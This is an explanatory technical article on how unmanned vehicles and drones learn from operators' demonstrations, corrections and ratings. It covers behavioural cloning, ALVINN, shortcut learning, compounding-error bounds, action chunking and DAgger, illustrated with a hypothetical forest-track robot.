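# Teaching unmanned systems by demonstration and feedback: what they learn, how it transfers, and what operators believe they taught

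## What it means to teach an unmanned system by example

An unmanned system is a vehicle or robot with no person aboard that acts at least partly under its own control, such as a drone that inspects power lines or a wheeled robot that searches a damaged building. Engineers can write the rules for how it moves, or an operator can teach it by driving it, taking over when it errs, or rating what it does. A learning algorithm turns this input into a controller. The operator usually knows the task well but knows little about machine learning. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, trace this kind of teaching back to early work on programming by demonstration.

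In a hypothetical case, an operator wants a small wheeled robot to follow a forest track and stop whenever a closed barrier blocks the way. She drives it along the track 40 times by remote control, stopping at the barrier each time. Every drive takes place in dry weather during the day, and the barrier always stands beside a red post in the same clearing.

### From recorded drives to a policy

At each instant the robot's sensors provide an observation, here a camera image, and the operator's hands on the remote control produce an action, here a steering angle and a speed. A computer on the robot stores the two as a pair, and the recording of a whole drive is a demonstration. If the computer stores ten pairs a second and a drive lasts three minutes, the 40 drives yield 72,000 pairs. The operator wants to get a policy from these pairs, a function that takes an observation and returns the next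 action, so that the robot can drive with nobody at the controls.

A deep network is a convenient form for that function. It consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and each connection between units carries an adjustable number, a weight. The weights start out random, so the first steering commands are nonsense. The training program runs a recorded image through the network, compares the resulting command with the operator's, and works out for every weight whether a slightly larger or a slightly smaller value would have shrunk the difference. It shifts all the weights a little in the better direction and goes on to other images, many thousands of times over. In symbols, it searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

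$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert a_i - \pi_\theta(o_i) \rVert^2$$

where $o_i$ is the $i$-th recorded observation, $a_i$ is what the operator did at that moment, and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is what the network would have done. (The squared difference is one common choice of error among several.) This is behavioural cloning, the plainest way to learn from demonstrations.

The formula measures only how closely the network's commands match the operator's on the $N$ recorded images. It has no term for barriers or for the operator's reasons. When an image is unlike any of the recorded ones, the network still outputs a command, but training has constrained that command only indirectly.

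### ALVINN, a van that learned from its driver

The first well-known case of a network that a person taught to drive is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. A person taught only the second version. The first, described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989), learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, because collecting enough varied real pictures looked too laborious. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the network later while somebody drove.

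In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), Pomerleau reported training a neural network to steer a van from a person's driving. The person drove at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while an on-board computer trained the network, using the latest camera image as input and the driver's current steering direction as the desired output. The network was tiny by present standards, with a 30-by-32-pixel input image, five units in the middle layer, 30 output units for steering directions and a total of 4,950 connection weights. Afterwards it drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, and could handle stretches of the road outside the training run.

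A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so her driving contains no examples of getting back there. Small errors could therefore take the van to positions Pomerleau's network had never seen. To supply the missing examples, he had the computer shift and rotate each image to make 14 more, as if the van were elsewhere on the road, and adjusted the steering direction to match.

Later systems used the same method on a larger scale. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) cites a self-driving car trained on around a hundred hours of human driving and a small drone that learned to navigate forest trails from data a person gathered by following the trail.

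### Why people teach instead of program

One reason is that many tasks are easier to show than to specify. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* lists what a programmer would have to do to make a vehicle follow a road by conventional means: decide which features of the image matter, write detectors for them, and devise a way to get from their positions to a steering direction. The programmer would have to start again for each new kind of road. For the forest track, this would soon mean defining the track's edge under fallen leaves, which the operator has never had to do to drive along it.

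Teaching by example can save a lot of time. In the 1989 work, half an hour of training produced a road follower about as good as one that other groups at the university had spent many months tuning. That comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage because it leaves out the time spent building the generator of artificial roads, but teaching by driving removed the need for the generator too.

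The other reason is that people in the field need to change what a machine does when no engineer is at hand. The US Army Research Laboratory made this case repeatedly between 2018 and 2020. In Conant's *Researchers develop new tools to train robots* (2018), the laboratory's Garrett Warnell argues that teams of soldiers and machines will end up in places neither has trained for, as in search and rescue, so people must be able to teach their machines quickly on the spot. *Army researchers teaching robots to be more reliable teammates for Soldiers* (Brady, 2018) describes a small wheeled robot that learned from a few driving demonstrations to keep near the edge of a road. One of its developers recommends the method for "on-the-fly learning in the field when mission requirements change."

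Conventional navigation software has settings that somebody must retune by hand for each new environment. In the U.S. Army announcement *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020), the researcher Jonathan Fink says that this takes extensive training in robotics and a lot of trial and error. Driving the robot with a game controller takes neither. *APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the research paper behind the announcement, also makes the point that users who don't understand navigation algorithms can still produce the behaviour they want by driving.

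The U.S. Army's *Army robots get driver education for difficult tasks* (2020) describes the most ambitious version of teaching by example. In its scenario, a robot knows the procedure for crossing a dangerous area but has never forded a river with its present load. During rehearsal, a soldier finds a river in friendly territory and steers the loaded robot across it repeatedly, until the system can give some assurance that it has learned the crossing. The announcement also cites the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which worried about systems that keep learning in service because nobody had a settled way to certify repeatedly that they had not learned behaviour outside their intended use.

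These statements of purpose came from a laboratory's press office, and the results behind them were more modest. Warnell's argument rested on 15 minutes of human feedback to a program that played an Atari bowling game. The game-controller method adjusted the settings of an existing navigation system on a real ground vehicle and did not train a driving network. The river crossing was a thought experiment at the start of a three-year project.

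The aim of having soldiers teach autonomous systems has survived, at least in part. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) describes a programme called Human Autonomy Teaming, whose tools are meant to let soldiers see when and why an autonomous system deviates from the plan, then correct it with "human-guided machine learning". The emphasis has moved from teaching a new skill to repairing one that went wrong. The U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground autonomy* (2026) describes off-road driving software passing from university research to a company, Overland AI, and does not mention soldiers as teachers. Its subject is research partnerships, so the omission is only weak evidence that interest has faded.

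### Demonstrations, corrections and ratings

Operators can teach in three ways, which differ in who is driving while the lesson goes on.

| Signal | On the forest track | What the learner gets | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The operator drives the whole route | Her action in every situation on her own path | Drive the full task, and drive it well |
| Correction | The robot drives, and she takes the controls when it drifts off the track | Her action in situations that the policy reached and handled badly | Watch, notice the error, and take over in time |
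| Evaluative feedback | The robot drives, and she presses "good" or "bad", or picks the better of two runs | A judgement of what the robot did, without the right action | Recognise a good run; she need not be able to drive |

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) divides the teaching of robot arms in the same way, into guiding the arm through the whole task, pushing it to fix part of a motion, and ranking its attempts.

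A demonstration provides the most information per second, but it covers only situations that a competent driver gets into, while corrections cover those the policy gets into. For this reason, *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) treats takeovers as a more targeted remedy for a policy's "blind spots" than further demonstrations.

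Ratings give the learner the least information. If the robot rolls up to the barrier without slowing and the operator presses "bad", the rating indicates only that something was wrong, and the learner has to find out by trial whether to brake, turn or reverse. A robot that issues ten commands a second also issues five more during the operator's half-second reaction time, so the algorithm has to estimate which command the operator was rating. Waytowich and colleagues point out that people's ratings shift as the learner improves, so an operator may rate an approach to the barrier "good" in the first hour and the same approach "bad" in the third.

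Demonstrations and takeovers generally demand more of the operator than ratings do, because both require somebody who can handle a moving robot. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) therefore propose ratings in *APPLE*. Some people would also rather not hold the joystick at all, for fear of causing a collision. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, found that cognitive load and perceived usability also differ significantly between ways of teaching, and they argue that such factors affect the quality of the resulting data.

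More teaching does not always buy more. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, tried all three signals on a real four-wheeled robot in obstacle courses. Their learner adjusted eight settings of a conventional path planner, such as maximum speed and the safety margin around obstacles. In the test of corrections, one of the authors followed the robot and intervened four times, twice because the planner could not find a way forward and twice because it was driving slowly or roughly for no good reason. In a course that the robot had not seen before, the average times over five runs were:

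- 109 seconds with the manufacturer's settings;
- 71 seconds after learning from the two rescues alone;
- 59 seconds after learning from all four interventions;
- 62 seconds after learning from a full demonstration, which added driving through the places where the planner had already done well.

The extra driving made results slightly worse, probably because the human had driven more cautiously than the planner in those places and the learned settings reproduced that caution. The gap between 71 and 59 seconds matters because an inattentive operator will still rescue a stuck robot but may well let poor driving pass, and the learner then gets no feedback on it.

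In a separate comparison, ratings did about as well as corrections (84 against 86 seconds in an unfamiliar course, a difference within the noise). The same should not be expected of the forest-track robot. Ratings of "good" and "bad" quickly narrow the options when there are only eight settings to choose, but a network that steers from camera images can go wrong in far more ways. The teacher in the correction test was also a roboticist, so the result is little guide to how a forester or a rescue worker would do.

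### What the operator wants, gives, gets and believes

When the robot stops neatly at the barrier, saying that the operator has taught it to stop at barriers conflates four things. The intended rule is what she wants the robot to do in every relevant situation, which here means stopping at any closed barrier, on any track, including in rain. The data are the 40 drives to one barrier that she gave it. The learned rule is what the trained policy does across all the relevant situations. The fourth is her belief about the learned rule, which she has formed mostly by watching the robot.

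The recordings don't cover every situation in which the operator means her rule to apply. They contain no rain, no barrier without a red post and no other clearing. They can also contain things she never meant to teach, like the excess caution in the obstacle-course demonstrations. Sometimes the rule she has in mind is incomplete. If nobody has asked her what the robot should do at a half-open barrier, she may not have an answer yet, and the recordings can't supply one however carefully she drives.

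Even faultless demonstrations do not determine which rule the system learns. "Stop when a bar blocks the track", "stop at a red post" and "stop in this clearing" produce the same commands in all 40 drives, so they have the same training error. A network may learn a shortcut, which is a rule based on a cue that merely accompanied the right action.

Pomerleau trained one ALVINN network on a dirt road whose surface looked much like its surroundings but which had a distinct ditch along the right side. The network drove well in the direction of training, but in the other direction it swerved from one side of the road to the other. It had developed only weak detectors for the road and steered mainly by the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The driver had steered correctly throughout the training recording.

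The operator's belief about what the robot learned can also differ from the rule it actually learned. Suppose she tests the forest-track robot ten more times in the clearing and it stops every time. Her confidence will naturally rise, but the bar rule, the post rule and the clearing rule all predict ten stops, so the tests give her no reason to prefer one over another. She can also err in the other direction and keep the robot off a new track that it would have handled well. How people form such beliefs in practice is a question for user studies.

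Separating the operator's belief from the rule the robot learned is useful because a wrong rule does much less harm when she knows about it. If she knows that the robot stops for red posts, she can put one at every barrier or send it only down tracks where every barrier already has one. But if she thinks it has learned to stop for barriers, she will send it down a track where the barrier has no post, and it may not stop.

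Pomerleau found out about the ditch by driving the other way and then examining what the five middle units responded to. The forest-track operator can run the first kind of test on any robot, if she thinks to move the post. Examining the units was practical with 4,950 weights but is far harder with the millions in a modern network.

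## Learning from demonstrations by copying the operator

In behavioural cloning, the operator gives no further input after her last drive, and the robot learns only from the 40 recordings. Even the largest current robot policies learn mostly by copying people, so they share the weaknesses of this simple method.

### The data set, the loss and the controller

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines behavior cloning as follows. An expert performs the task $n$ times, and each performance yields a sequence of $T$ observation-action pairs. The learner then picks the policy with the lowest loss on these recordings from a policy class $\Pi$. For a network, $\Pi$ is the set of all functions it can compute with different weights. The goal is to perform about as well as the expert, who need not be skilled, so a perfect clone of an operator who always brakes late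 will also brake late.

The squared difference between the two commands is a suitable loss for a network that returns a single steering angle. A network can also return a probability for each possible action, and the usual loss is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)}$$

which is small when the network gave a high probability to what the operator did. This is the log loss. Language models learn to predict the next word with the same formula.

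An engineer would normally set aside a few whole drives, say five of the 40, train the network on the other 35, and stop when the error on the five no longer falls. Setting aside random images would be a poor check, because images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and the network would be tested on near copies of its training data. Even testing on whole drives can't show whether the network brakes for the barrier or for the red post.

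A low error on held-out drives doesn't guarantee good driving either. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) use this error only to analyse how well a policy fits the data. They measure success separately by letting the policy do the task.

In use, the controller runs the network on a new image ten times a second. The network's weights no longer change, and the simplest version has no map and no memory of earlier images.

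### Left or right of the tree

Suppose a tree stands in the middle of the track. The operator passes it on the left in 20 drives, steering 20 degrees left, and on the right in the other 20, steering 20 degrees right. The images just before the tree look the same in all 40 drives, so a network with a single output has to return the same angle $a$ for all of them. Its average squared loss is

$$\tfrac12 (a+20)^2 + \tfrac12 (a-20)^2 = a^2 + 400$$

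Steering 20 degrees left or right, as the operator did, gives a loss of 800. Steering straight ahead gives 400, the lowest possible value. Training therefore produces a policy that drives into the tree, even though every demonstration was good. Another 40 drives with the same mix of left and right turns would not change the result.

The remedy is to let the network represent two answers at once. One way is to divide the range of steering angles into bins and have the network output a probability for each. After training with the log loss, the bins around 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right each get about half the probability, and the controller samples one of them. Many VLAs do this, treating each bin as a token, like the word pieces a language model handles, so that a network built for text can produce motor commands.

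Rounding to bins adds its own error. With 256 bins over a 60-degree range, the angle is off by up to 0.12 degrees. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, point out that more demonstrations do not remove this error, but they show that it grows only polynomially with the length of the task if disturbances to the robot die out and the policy does not change abruptly between similar situations. Some systems learn their action tokens from the data instead of using equal bins. These systems can have a small rounding error on the recorded drives and still produce a policy that changes abruptly, so equal bins have the better guarantee.

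A diffusion policy achieves the same result without bins. During training, the program adds random noise to the operator's recorded action, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the image and the noisy action. In use, the computer starts with a random action and uses the network to remove noise in several rounds until a plausible action remains. At the tree, most starting values end up near 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right, and few near zero. The drawback is that each decision requires several passes through the network.

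Engineers can also limit what the teacher controls. Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, trained a drone to fly between rows of fruit and nut trees by copying a human pilot. With full control of the drone, the pilot might climb above the trees or fly very slowly, and training gave inconsistent results. The researchers therefore let the pilot control only the rate of turning, while conventional software held height and forward speed constant. That worked, but it limited what anyone could teach. A forest-track robot built this way could never learn to stop at a barrier, because the operator would not control its speed and so could not demonstrate stopping.

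It is less clear how often the tree problem decides whether a policy works. Lazzati and colleagues say that diffusion policies rarely show much of this two-answer behaviour in practice, and the ones they trained did not. Their evidence comes from robot arms, and vehicles may differ because there are often two good routes around an obstacle. Still, handling the tree problem is probably not the main reason diffusion policies have done well.

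### Chunks of actions and pre-trained models

A policy that chooses left or right anew ten times a second can still switch back and forth in front of the tree. Action chunking commits it to a sequence of actions. The network predicts the next $k$ actions from one image, and the controller carries out some or all of them before the network predicts again from a new image. Lazzati and colleagues trace the practice in its present form to two systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy. To their knowledge, nearly every large-scale effort to train robot policies since then has used it.

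If a robot predicts actions in chunks of 20 and carries out ten a second, it acts on the same image for two seconds. At one metre per second, it travels two metres in that time. If a barrier comes into view just after a prediction, the robot starts braking up to two seconds late. A controller can shorten this delay by carrying out only the first few actions of each chunk before predicting again.

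VLAs usually combine chunks with either tokens or diffusion. They differ from the forest-track network mainly in that they have already learned from large collections of images and text, and usually from recordings of many other robots. An engineer then fine-tunes the VLA by continuing its training on the operator's 40 drives, each paired with an instruction such as "follow the track and stop at the barrier". The instruction is an extra input, but the training goal stays the same.

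### Why small errors compound

Unlike a mistake in classifying a photograph, a wrong steering command changes the next image the system receives, so the policy's own errors cause covariate shift. If the robot steers slightly too far left, the track appears further to the right than it ever did in the operator's drives. The next command is then less reliable, and the robot may drift further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Suppose a drive lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy's action at step $t$ differs from the operator's in the situations the operator gets into, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities.

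Consider the first step at which the policy does something she would not have done. Until then the robot has been in the same situations as she would have been, so the probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After it, nothing is known about the policy, and in the worst case every remaining step, including this one, costs the full 1. There are $T-t+1$ such steps. Adding up over all possible times of the first mistake gives

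$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) caps the bound at $T$, since a drive cannot lose more than $T$ steps, and attributes the square to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake.

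Suppose the policy takes the robot out of familiar situations with probability 0.001 at each step. If the robot never gets back, the expected number of lost steps is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-0.999^t)$. The table compares this robot with one that has a 1-in-20 chance of getting back at each step off course.

| Length of drive | Lost steps, no recovery | Upper bound | Lost steps, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
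| 100 steps (10 seconds) | 4.9 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 368 | 1,000 | 19 |
| 1,800 steps (3 minutes) | 966 | 1,800 | 35 |

If the robot cannot recover from errors, it spends about 75 times as many steps lost on a drive ten times as long. On a three-minute drive along the forest track, it would be lost more than half the time, and it would stay in familiar situations to the end in only 17% of drives. An operator who tested it for ten seconds at a time would see a problem in about one test in ten. If the robot can recover, the number of steps it spends lost grows roughly in proportion to the length of the drive, and at the same error rate it would be lost for about 2% of the drive.

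*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation mostly about robot arms, still lists compounding errors among the problems that undermine trained policies outside the laboratory.

### What the quadratic bound takes for granted

The bound is a worst case, and it depends on premises that a real robot may not satisfy.

The most important assumption behind Ross and Bagnell's bound is that nothing helps the robot get back on course. Foster and colleagues note that the bound is tight for some problems with only three states, so it can't be improved without further assumptions. A wide track with gentle edges is much more forgiving than those problems. The rate $\varepsilon$ must also hold in use, so the bound covers only the same track under the same conditions, not rain or new barriers.

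The bound also depends on the scoring. If the score penalizes every second off the track, early mistakes add more to the total penalty than late ones. If only arrival counts, the penalty for a drive is at most 1, and the same argument gives $\varepsilon T$ instead of $\varepsilon T^2$.

Finally, the argument treats each action as a match or a mismatch. This makes sense for a choice between braking and not braking, but little sense for a steering angle. If the network steers 3.1 degrees where the operator steered 3.0, that counts as a mismatch, so $\varepsilon$ would be close to 1 even for an excellent policy.

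Foster and colleagues took up the case where matching is possible and reached a more optimistic result. For behavioural cloning with the log loss, the shortfall compared with the expert is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $R$ is the maximum score for a whole drive. The length $T$ does not appear, so if the robot scores 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, a long route needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step can score 1, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

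This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose argument starts from the error rate per step and multiplies by $T$ to bound the chance of any mistake during the drive. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly from the number of drives, which avoids one factor of $T$. They tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and performance did not get worse as the tasks got longer. In both cases, the demonstrators were programs that had learned the task by trial and error.

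The premises are also demanding. The policy class has to contain the expert's own policy, one network has to serve every step of the drive (which is normal practice), and the expert has to act the same way every time the same situation arises, which people don't do. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with the square of the drive's length when every step counts.

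The formula also gives no useful numerical limit for the forest track. Even for a network as small as ALVINN, with 4,950 weights stored at 8 bits each, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 27,000. With 40 drives, the formula's limit on the shortfall is then about 5,500 times the largest shortfall possible. The formula is best read as describing how the need for data grows with the length of the task.

### Steering angles are harder to copy than discrete choices

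With continuous actions, the robot's error depends on how small deviations grow. In a toy model, each step multiplies the robot's sideways error by a fixed factor and adds 1 millimetre. If the factor is 0.95, the error levels off at about 20 millimetres. If it is 1, the error reaches 100 millimetres after 100 steps. If it is 1.05, the error reaches 2.6 metres after 100 steps and, in theory, 346 metres after 200. This last error grows exponentially, which over long drives is far worse than the quadratic growth in the bound.

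Copying a steady driver on a stable machine is not always safe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which the machine is exponentially stable both by itself and under the expert, meaning that the effects of a disturbance shrink by a constant factor, such as 0.95, at each step. The paper proves that, in these problems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the demonstrations can have an error in use that is exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data.

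The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. The demonstrations are too few to determine which machine the learner has. Each expert's way of steering keeps its own machine stable but would destabilise the other. A learner who copies the demonstrations closely must commit to one way of steering, which pushes the factor above 1 on one of the two machines. In the paper's simulation of such a system, plain behavioural cloning with squared loss did badly, a diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Sending no commands produced larger errors at first but eventually smaller errors than any learned policy, because the machine settled by itself.

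The theorem describes worst cases, and the exponential growth need not occur if the policy's actions can change abruptly between similar situations, if its randomness varies strongly with the situation, or if it acts on more than the current state, as a policy with chunks does. It also need not occur if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the ideal path. If the machine may be unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues show that in the worst case no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth.

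In 1990, Pomerleau shifted and rotated road images, an early way to widen the range of situations in the training data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that needs no image processing. While the expert drives, a program adds small random disturbances to the commands sent to the motors, but the recording keeps the commands the expert intended. The data then include small departures from the path and the expert's response to each. Some drives should be left undisturbed, because the disturbed ones drift from the path the expert would otherwise take.

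Zhang and colleagues prove that this avoids exponential growth even on unstable machines, provided that the machine and the expert respond smoothly and the expert can steady the machine. In simulated running robots, one round of disturbed demonstrations worked about as well as methods that repeatedly return to the expert. On the forest track, the robot would twitch slightly while the operator drove, and she would correct it without having to stage mistakes. The proof assumes an expert who responds at once and always in the same way, so a person with a joystick would probably provide noisier demonstrations.

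### Why chunks help, and whether they would help a vehicle

Zhang and colleagues also explain why action chunking can prevent errors from compounding. A policy that reacts to every small deviation can react wrongly, and doing so ten times a second can amplify its own errors. The policy does not react while a chunk runs, so if the machine is stable without feedback, deviations die down and the next prediction starts from a better position. For long enough chunks, their bound on the error in use is a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task lasts. The guarantee applies only if the controller carries out the chunk, not if the policy predicts 20 actions and the controller uses only the first.

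They add that chunking is "not a silver bullet", because it depends on stability without feedback. Robot arms often have this stability because the policy sends a target position and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards it despite small disturbances.

Steering a vehicle is different because replaying the operator's steering commands does not correct an error in heading. A wheeled robot whose heading is off by 2 degrees will be 35 centimetres off its line after 10 metres. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the forest-track robot as described. It might come closer to applying if the policy sent target positions along the track to a controller that could measure where the robot was. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the growth of cloning errors depends on how strongly the low-level controller responds to a deviation, so the same network with the same demonstrations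 could do well on one robot and badly on another because of a controller setting the operator never sees.

Lazzati and colleagues tested the usual explanations for chunking and found a different mix of causes. They trained diffusion policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations per task. The person's action was easier to predict from an observation ten steps old than from the current one. People react with a delay, so the action recorded next to an image is partly a response to an earlier image. In the forest-track data, with ten image-command pairs a second and a reaction time of half a second, each steering command responds to an image recorded about five pairs earlier.

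They then had a policy compute a new action at every step from an old observation. This policy did as well as chunking or better across the 90 tasks. The same held for π0.5, a VLA fine-tuned on Libero tasks. So on these tasks, copying with a delay was enough, and the robot did not need to commit to a sequence of actions.

In other settings, the delay explained only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to a kind of averaging. A network that predicts 20 actions from each image has in effect learned 20 policies, one for each delay, and using several of them is more robust than relying on one. Switching between these delays at random performed as well as chunking in every simulated and real setting they tried.

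Zhang and colleagues prove that running the chunk without feedback protects against the worst case, while Lazzati and colleagues find that standard arm tasks rarely need that protection. Both can be true, since the hard cases in the proofs are artificial and benchmark tasks are not chosen to be unstable. The delay result seems more useful for a vehicle. It suggests pairing each image with the action that followed half a second later, which, unlike a long chunk, lets a fresh image influence every command. Nobody in these experiments tried it on a moving vehicle, where acting on an old image has its own risks.

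### A drone that copied its pilot

The orchard drone of Wei and colleagues is an example of copying a person outside the laboratory. It has four rotors, weighs 1.8 kilograms, and flies at 0.6 metres per second, about two metres above the ground. Satellite positioning is unreliable under the trees, so the drone has to navigate between the rows using images from a forward-facing colour camera.

Its network has two parts, which learned from different data. The first is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into 256 numbers and learns by rebuilding the image from them. It learned from 110,551 images, about two hours of recording across three seasons and different weather, without any pilot commands. The second is a small network with two layers of 256 units. It takes the 256 numbers and the drone's attitude and velocity, and returns one number, the rate of turning, 30 times a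 second. It learned by behavioural cloning with squared loss.

The pilot provided a small part of the data, about 35 minutes of flight in total. The first demonstrations produced 23,557 observation-action pairs. In three further rounds, which used a variant of the DAgger algorithm, the drone flew itself and the pilot took over when it seemed about to get into trouble. These takeovers added 5,193, 2,507 and 630 pairs, fewer each round because the policy needed less rescuing.

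After three rounds, the pilot had to intervene less than 10% of the time on average in the six training rows, and the drone completed some rows without help. At 30 commands a second, flying one 73-metre row takes about 3,700 commands. If one command in a thousand had sent the drone irrecoverably off course, only about 3 flights in 100 would have reached the end. So the trained drone must have made errors less often than that or recovered from most of them, and probably both, since the pilot's interventions had shown it how to recover.

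The results for copying alone were less convincing. According to the published algorithm, the drone had learned only from the original demonstrations when it flew the first round, and it still needed help to get past obstacles. In that round, a simple linear formula using hand-picked image features needed slightly fewer interventions than the deep network. By the third round, the network was clearly better than the formula. The evidence that it beat another neural network was weaker (p = 0.07, which counts as significant only because Wei and colleagues set their threshold at 10% instead of the usual 5%). One pilot provided all the demonstrations and takeovers in this comparison, so we can't tell from it how much the result depends on who teaches.

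### Copying a planner instead of a person

Many impressive results in drone flight come from copying a computer program. In the University of Zurich's 2021 work on forest flight (Loquercio and colleagues), the teacher was a planner that ran in a simulator and had full information about the drone and nearby obstacles. The student network learned to produce similar flight paths from the data the drone's own sensors would provide. Wei and colleagues describe the general method, in which the teacher uses privileged information that the student will not have, and note its success in urban driving, legged robots and fast drones.

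The student learns by supervised copying whether the teacher is a human pilot or a planner, but a planner has several advantages. It can supply an action for any position, including ones where the student has already gone wrong, as often as the engineers like and without getting tired or breaking a drone. This removes much of the shortage of recovery examples that lets errors compound. A planner can also be made to respond consistently, which makes it closer than a human pilot to the expert assumed in the more optimistic theorems.

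It needs a good simulator, however. Realistic simulators of orchards are scarce, so Wei and colleagues collected all their data in the field. Engineers must also write down the planner's goal in advance. If they could write down "stop at any closed barrier" well enough for a planner to follow, nobody would need the operator's 40 drives. A success rate from planner-taught flight therefore shows that a network can fly from camera images, but it provides almost no evidence that a forester could teach the network something new.

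An operator giving a demonstration may react to things the robot's camera does not record. Wei and colleagues wanted their pilot to fly using the drone's own camera, but the video link was too unreliable among the trees, so the pilot watched the drone and its surroundings directly. A pilot watching this way can turn the drone away from a branch outside the camera's 70-degree view. The recorded image then shows no reason for the turn, so the network can only treat the turn as noise or associate it with something else in the image. The drone still learned to fly well enough. The forest-track operator creates the same problem if she walks behind her robot and brakes for a barrier that its camera has not yet picked up.

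## Learning from corrections and takeovers

A correction is an action from the operator that replaces what the policy did, in a situation the policy has reached on its own. She can give it in three forms:

- Labels: the policy stays in control, and she gives the command she would have given, either at the time on a joystick that has no effect or later over a recording.
- Takeovers: the robot obeys her until she hands control back.
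- Changed settings: her driving alters numbers in a conventional planner, such as how far it keeps from obstacles, and the planner goes on choosing the actions.

### DAgger, step by step

The standard algorithm for learning from labels is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. On the forest track it would go like this:

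1. The operator drives the track, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy drives. For each image, the operator gives the command she would have given, and the program stores the image with her command. The robot carries out the policy's command.
3. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for several rounds. At the end, the engineers keep the policy that agrees best with the operator in the situations it reaches itself.

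If the first policy drifts to the left edge of the track, the program adds images from there to the data, paired with the operator's command "steer right". It keeps the old pairs because a policy trained only on the latest round would get too many examples of trouble and too few of ordinary driving. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the operator's task as asking "Do I agree with the learner's action?" and, if not, giving the correct action. On the forest track, the operator would have to do this ten times a second.

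### Why the error grows with the length of the drive and not its square

The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound for behavioural cloning assumes nothing about how the policy behaves after its first mistake. DAgger collects data in the situations that follow a mistake, so the error rate can be defined over the situations the policy itself reaches. Let $\varepsilon_t$ now be the probability that the policy disagrees with the operator at step $t$ in those situations, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the drive.

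Imagine a drive in which the policy controls the first $t$ steps and the operator controls the rest. If the handover comes one step later, only one action changes hands. The policy disagrees with the operator on that action with probability $\varepsilon_t$. Let $u$ be the most that one such disagreement can add to the cost of the rest of the drive when the operator drives from there on. Moving the handover from the start of the drive to its end takes $T$ of these changes, so

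$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\,\varepsilon_t \;=\; uT\varepsilon$$

Suppose the operator can always bring the robot back within two seconds, or 20 steps. If the policy's error rate is 0.001, it loses at most 36 steps on a three-minute drive of 1,800 steps. The cloning bound for the same numbers is 3,240 steps, which is more than the drive contains.

The assumption about recovery is implicit in $u$, which depends on the operator and the terrain. If a robot drifts onto the verge, the operator loses only a few steps. If it slides into a ditch, every remaining step is lost no matter who is in control, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee is therefore more useful for staying on the track than for stopping at the barrier, because no operator can undo a collision.

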